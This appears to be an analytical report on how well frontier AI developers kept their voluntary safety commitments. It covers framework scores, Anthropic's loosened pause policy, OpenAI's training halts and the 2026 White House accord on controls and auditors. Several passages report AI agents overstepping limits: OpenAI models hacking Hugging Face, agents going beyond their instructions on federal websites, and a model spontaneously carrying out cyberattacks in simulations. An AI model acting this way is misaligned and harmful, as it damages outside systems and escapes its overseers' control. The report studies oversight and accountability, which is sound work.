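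The study is better evidence of what companies were willing to document than of what they did. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was also critical, though several people told the publication that the commitments had been a good first step, partly because they let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to do

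The promises made in Seoul in 2024 were more demanding because each company had to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had produced.

They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four groups that counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Anthropic, for example, received 100% on how often it would test its models because it set both a time limit and a limit on growth in computing power. Naver received 90%, and seven companies received 10% or less.

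Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately strict. It came from industries that had decades to develop their practices.

A fairer standard is what AI companies had already promised. The researchers combined the best scores any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median was 20%. G42 had a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI had a standing group of safety advisers, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. Most companies had none of these, though they could have copied them without any scientific advance.

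On risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39%, so companies had little to copy from one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The 54% may overstate what a leading developer could easily adopt. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that the researchers considered the frontier, and a company with weaker models can promise strict safeguards knowing it may not need them soon. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's scores were too generous.

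These scores do not measure compliance. A company could keep every promise in a framework that scored 10%, or ignore one that scored 90%. The researchers judged whether a company had committed to a process, but could not tell whether the process was any good. A company might score well for promising to act at a certain capability threshold, even if a dangerous model could fall below it.

Changes to the frameworks make compliance even harder to track. xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind changed one threshold from AI that roughly doubled the pace of AI research to AI that "substantially" accelerated it. Both changes made the promises easier to keep. Stelling and colleagues noted that such changes might reflect lessons learned,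 but neither company clearly explained them.

### Grades for behaviour

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. Its experts have done so four times since late 2024, when they graded six companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine.

| | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
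| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

For the 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent it to seven experts. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The experts graded companies in up to six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

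Small changes in the table mean little. OpenAI's latest score, for example, was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute also changes what it assesses between editions. In 2026 it added indicators for military work and serious safety incidents, so a lower grade may partly reflect the new indicators. xAI's fall is harder to attribute to these factors. One expert found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, and others criticised the company over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children.

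The institute also asks companies questions that their published documents do not answer. Five companies replied in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". A month later, OpenAI models still in testing hacked Hugging Face. The survey had already shown that companies' promises about releases did not cover what could go wrong before a release.

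However, the index is a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises, because it covers many things they never promised. One indicator is whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether they answered the institute's survey. A company that disagrees with the institute about superintelligence can therefore lose credit without breaking a promise.

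Companies that publish their model weights, as Mistral and DeepSeek do, have a further reason to object. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A company can hardly do this once anyone can download the weights. Neither the White House nor the Seoul promises ruled out open release, though the experts may have been right to count the resulting loss of control as a danger. Scores can also leave out the benefits of openness. Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI no point for advancing safety research, while acknowledging that its open models help other people do it.

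Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers' openness on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The rise came partly from a change of method, as developers began supplying information themselves, some of it never disclosed before. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, compared with IBM's 95. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power, as OpenAI had been when it released GPT-4.

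### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published no safety report with it. The company had promised the White House a report on every significant new model, and had promised in Seoul to explain publicly how it was carrying out its safety commitments. It told reporters that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

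Google published a six-page document on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Specialists complained that it had too little detail for them to judge whether the model was safe, and Google published a longer version on 28 April.

On 29 August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to state which outside bodies test each model and when. Google said it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. According to Time, the institute received the model only after Google had released it.

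Google's answer is correct if the commitments are read strictly. The Seoul text required companies to assess a model's risks before deployment, and Google said it had done that. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a date for publishing the results, and the Seoul text asked companies to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all". But neither text made an exception for experimental releases. A safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a new model, and for three weeks they had no report. The parliamentarians' proposals would have closed these gaps, which suggests that the original promises had left them open.

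### Frameworks that never appeared

Missing the Seoul deadline was a clearer failure, because the promise had a date. Companies were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had still not published one when they finished their study, long after the summit:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, from China
- Mistral, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
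- Inflection, from the United States

IBM and Samsung, which had also signed, appear neither on this list nor among the 12 companies that the researchers graded.

Inflection has the best excuse, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, and it was no longer really competing to build the most powerful models. Mistral later signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies with the most powerful models to send a framework to EU officials. Officials may therefore see a Mistral framework that the public cannot. That would help to make its models safer, but it would not fulfil the company's promise in Seoul to publish one.

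The Future of Life Institute reported that by June 2026 neither Mistral nor Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had published a safety framework. The institute still gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks, partly because the company had signed the commitments and partly because it had a safety team.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a short document like a system card, even though its framework had promised to share test results. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded the thresholds in the draft, as Stelling and colleagues note. The final framework, which came out the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have decided that they were badly designed, and a company should be able to correct a bad threshold. But it dropped them after releasing a model that had passed them, so an outsider could not tell a correction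 from an excuse.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

The three main sets of scores put the same companies near the top.

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
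| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues based their method on the Stanford index, which two of them had worked on. All the studies also favor companies that publish a lot, which is easier with a large policy staff.

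Studies differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. In one, Meta's framework scored higher by less than one percentage point before rounding, because it described possible disasters and its monitoring after release more concretely. Google DeepMind does better in the AI Safety Index, which also gives credit for research and testing. These results can both be right, because a company can do good safety work while promising little about it.

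Scores on the White House commitments contrast most sharply with those on the Stanford index. IBM scored 53% on the commitments and 95 on the index, while OpenAI scored 83% and 35. The index scores companies partly on whether they disclose their training data and computing power, which the White House never asked them to do. Both scores are of little use as a general measure of whether a company can be trusted.

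Similar studies can give very different impressions of the same company. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, while SaferAI gave it 34%. Anthropic had rewritten the policy between the two assessments, but most of the gap probably comes from their different standards. SaferAI compared the company with the nuclear and aviation industries, while the Index's panel used school grades and gave no company above a B+ in any category.

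### Letting a reviewer inside

Settling most of these disputes would require someone to look inside the companies, not just better scoring of public documents. Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews for this purpose. They described several versions, from limited to comprehensive, and considered who should carry out the review, what evidence the reviewer should see and how much the public should learn. They acknowledged that reviews could be expensive, expose sensitive information and embarrass the company.

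A review would have quickly answered the question about OpenAI's insider threat programme, because the reviewer could have asked to see the programme. A review could also have shown whether xAI changed its thresholds because of Grok 4's results, if the company had kept records of the decision.

Two companies had promised regular outside reviews by the time Stelling and colleagues graded them. G42 committed to an external audit every year. Anthropic committed to a review roughly once a year, covering only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its biological weapons tests and sent the results to the right people, but would not have to judge whether the tests could detect a dangerous model. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

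Reviewers also need to be independent. The AI Safety Index panel found that hardly any company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. Payment does not make a tester dishonest. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under laws and professional rules, while a company could choose its AI testers, limit what they saw and decide whether to publish their findings. All 12 frameworks scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside reports.

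### What companies would have done anyway

A full review could establish whether a company had kept a promise, but not whether the promise had changed the company's behavior, because that depends on what the company would have done without it.

It is hard to tell from the White House scores whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence from the start of 2023, so they gave credit for some conduct that came before the commitments. OpenAI earned both points for rewarding people who report flaws, and the scoring notes cite its bug bounty programme as the evidence, but OpenAI had launched that programme before it made the commitments in July 2023. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to advertise anyway.

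Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before July 2023, and the study left out companies that never signed. The companies that signed in July averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The July companies may have scored higher because they had more time to act, but Wang and colleagues thought it more likely that their existing practices matched the commitments better. The White House had first approached the companies most involved in the work it wanted to encourage.

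The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and allows a rough comparison between those that signed the Seoul agreement and those that did not. Five of the seven signatories have published frameworks, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not. This is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit. Among these companies, the agreement could have produced a first framework only at Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba also work under Chinese regulation, so they are poor guides to what Meta and xAI would have done without the agreement.

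## What became of the promise to pause

A pause commitment can hurt a company more than any other part of a safety framework, because keeping it means holding back a valuable model while competitors continue. Anthropic made the firmest such commitment in 2023, promising to stop training or delay a release whenever the required safeguards were not ready. It loosened its policy in stages over the next two years and dropped the commitment in February 2026. Nine months later, the company delayed its next training run, although no policy required it to.

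### Wider exceptions in 2024 and 2025

The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is imminent.

In October 2024 Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote now let it lower those safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protection. The earlier exception had required both a bad actor and an approaching disaster. If Anthropic used the new one, it would have to press the US government to regulate.

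The same revision softened the tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), signs of self-copying would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, but would lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequency over thoroughness.

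The policy still had some effect. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release, even though he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests the team decided the model was less powerful than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

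Three months later, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not need to pause. But Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully done so. The policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the promised warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic's changelog, however, dates the decision to drop this commitment to 31 March 2025, less than two months before the model's release.

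On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by customers was the greater danger. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made exceptions for competitors. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy models with "High" capabilities "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A new clause let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase that danger. It would also have to announce that it was relaxing them and keep its safeguards stricter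 than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's revision of February 2025 was firmer in some ways than its first framework. It recommended a level of security for each threshold. If a model had reached a misuse threshold, an internal governance body had to approve its safety case before general release. But Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended the safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

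### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to keep out government hackers, which had been a commitment for more capable models, became an industry recommendation. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

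The timing of one change looks bad. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The remaining threshold was much higher and applied to an AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In Anthropic's defence, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, without conceding that the old rule required one.

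Anthropic added four things in version 3.0:

1. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says whether it has met the goals but does not treat them as binding.
2. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.
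3. Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a report, and publish their views, if it covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.
4. Anthropic will delay development or match other companies' safeguards under certain conditions that depend on its competitors.

No Anthropic model needed an outside review when the policy came out, although the company was testing the review process. By April it had met two of its roadmap goals by completing an internal report on data retention and launching its ambitious security research projects.

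The competitor conditions require a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a model above the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until it matches them. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

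Neither delay is likely to be required often. The first applies only when no competitor is close, and Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The other doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic has therefore promised no delay in a close race that includes a careless company. It clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can.

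### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed three problems. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, the federal government now put economic growth and competition ahead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels in a way that was easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

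Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy, and they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also wrote that the old policy gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could stop the company's work. Without that penalty, staff might be franker about the danger.

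They still worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. They also worried that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work in most cases. If competition was the real obstacle, they thought, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Some people complained that Anthropic had made its pause commitment seem more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company did not correct that impression. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never released a model when its own policy required a pause. It withdrew the promise before it came due, so "broken" is too strong a word for the pause promise, though it fits the promise about ASL-4 better. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes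 hard to keep. The pause promise mainly had an effect inside Anthropic, which says that having to comply led it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own framework, but it may not help much here. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so the fines probably apply to that document and not to its more ambitious policy.

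### Whether a pause by one company makes the world less safe

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are each about to train a dangerous model. The careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless company's has a 2% chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is just under 3%. If the careful company pauses, the risk falls to 2%, unless the pause makes the careless company more dangerous. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the careless company's risk by more than about half.

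A pause by a careful company could backfire, because the company might have discovered a safety technique that a competitor would have copied, or persuaded a government to act. The safer the company's model, the more easily a pause backfires, because stopping a safer model removes less risk. But Anthropic has not shown that it has this much influence, and its influence can also increase the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic pushes others to race as well. A company that stops would remove some of that pressure, and might convince governments that the danger is real.

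The argument is stronger for misuse than for a model that might escape during training. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so if a careless competitor's model already gives that help, another equally capable model adds little risk. But every company's training run is a separate chance for a model to escape.

Any developer can also argue that it is the careful company whose absence would make things worse. By 2025 all three leading companies had written some version of this argument into their frameworks, though they cannot all be right. If each waits for the others to pause, none of them will, even if they would all prefer to.

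In July 2026, 1,224 staff at frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that companies and countries faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. The letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic had meanwhile proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause at the same time, subject to verification. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one competitor would always refuse.

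The length of a pause also matters. A company that stopped alone for a year could lose its place among the leaders and most of its influence, but one that stopped for two weeks, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, would probably lose very little.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for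 two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI's framework does not seem to have required the two-week halt. It requires safeguards during development only for models at its "Critical" level, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". The attack explains the halt much better, and OpenAI named it as one of the reasons for slowing down. OpenAI also concluded that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

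The framework did apply to Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. A model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

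This is the clearest public case of a developer limiting its own work because a model might have crossed a threshold the developer had set in advance. OpenAI treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution and announced it. But only some of the work stopped, and OpenAI alone decided what could continue. The public anger over Hugging Face may also have made it easier to follow the rules.

OpenAI began a second halt to training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press called this a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*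 (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

Pausing did not guarantee a better-behaved model. On the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than its predecessors.

### Calls to slow down in September 2026

The Hugging Face attack reached people whom years of warnings about extinction had not. In ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians were still talking mostly about data centres. Anger about the centres then merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents, and by September Senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson were both giving attention to the danger. News of Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon's public resignation also spread far beyond the technology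 press.

In mid-September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually agreements that included China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support. Altman also agreed to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

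The proposal persuaded neither the US nor the Chinese government, the two that mattered most. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. The two countries did agree later that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The one-page text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

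1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and any problems get fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure problems get fixed

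None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or hold back a release. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. They note that companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to.

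| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Eight promises, with a list of dangers to test for; some wording too vague to check | Four layers of control, with fewer dangers listed and no deadlines |
| Monitoring | No one to check compliance | An outside auditor for each company, with no agreed standard or method of selection |
| Public reports | A report on every significant new model | None among the four layers |
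| Penalties | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by assigning an outside auditor to check each company's controls. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers give the public no right to see the findings. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still meet its commitment.

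The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord, which includes a promise missing from the 2023 commitments: to stop a company's own models from hacking outside systems. The accord is still far weaker than what some of the signatories had asked for that month. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, suggests that this suits them, because any later law based on the accord would require what the largest companies already do and impose new costs on smaller ones. Such a law might have that effect, but it would be an odd aim for companies that had just asked for stricter rules.

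### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC disclosed its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September, the day after the accord was signed. AI Central reports that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so the accord did not prompt it. The agency was examining how companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about them. It planned to demand documents and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had investigated several of the incidents.

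This goes well beyond the FTC's 2023 demand, which concerned OpenAI alone. The agency could use compulsory testimony to learn what executives knew when they described their safeguards to the public. Its interest in METR could make outside evaluators more careful, or less willing to do evaluations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has publicly called the companies' safety campaign a way to shut out competitors, so he may distrust their warnings as much as their assurances.

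### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve its security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. No particular incident had caused the delay, and he would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

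Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because the company was the only source for both the old and new dates. But it also found that Anthropic had told investors, in the prospectus filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. This is better evidence than the essay, because a false statement in a prospectus could break securities law.

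Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although some funds had to buy them because the company was joining a stock index.

A pause this short by one company probably gives the world little extra time, but it also does little to help careless competitors. Its value therefore depends on what the company fixes during the pause, and outsiders can judge that only if Anthropic lets them see the work.

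Amodei still called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety had improved to match. Anthropic had made a similar promise about its own models in 2023, and he now wanted the restriction to apply to every company.
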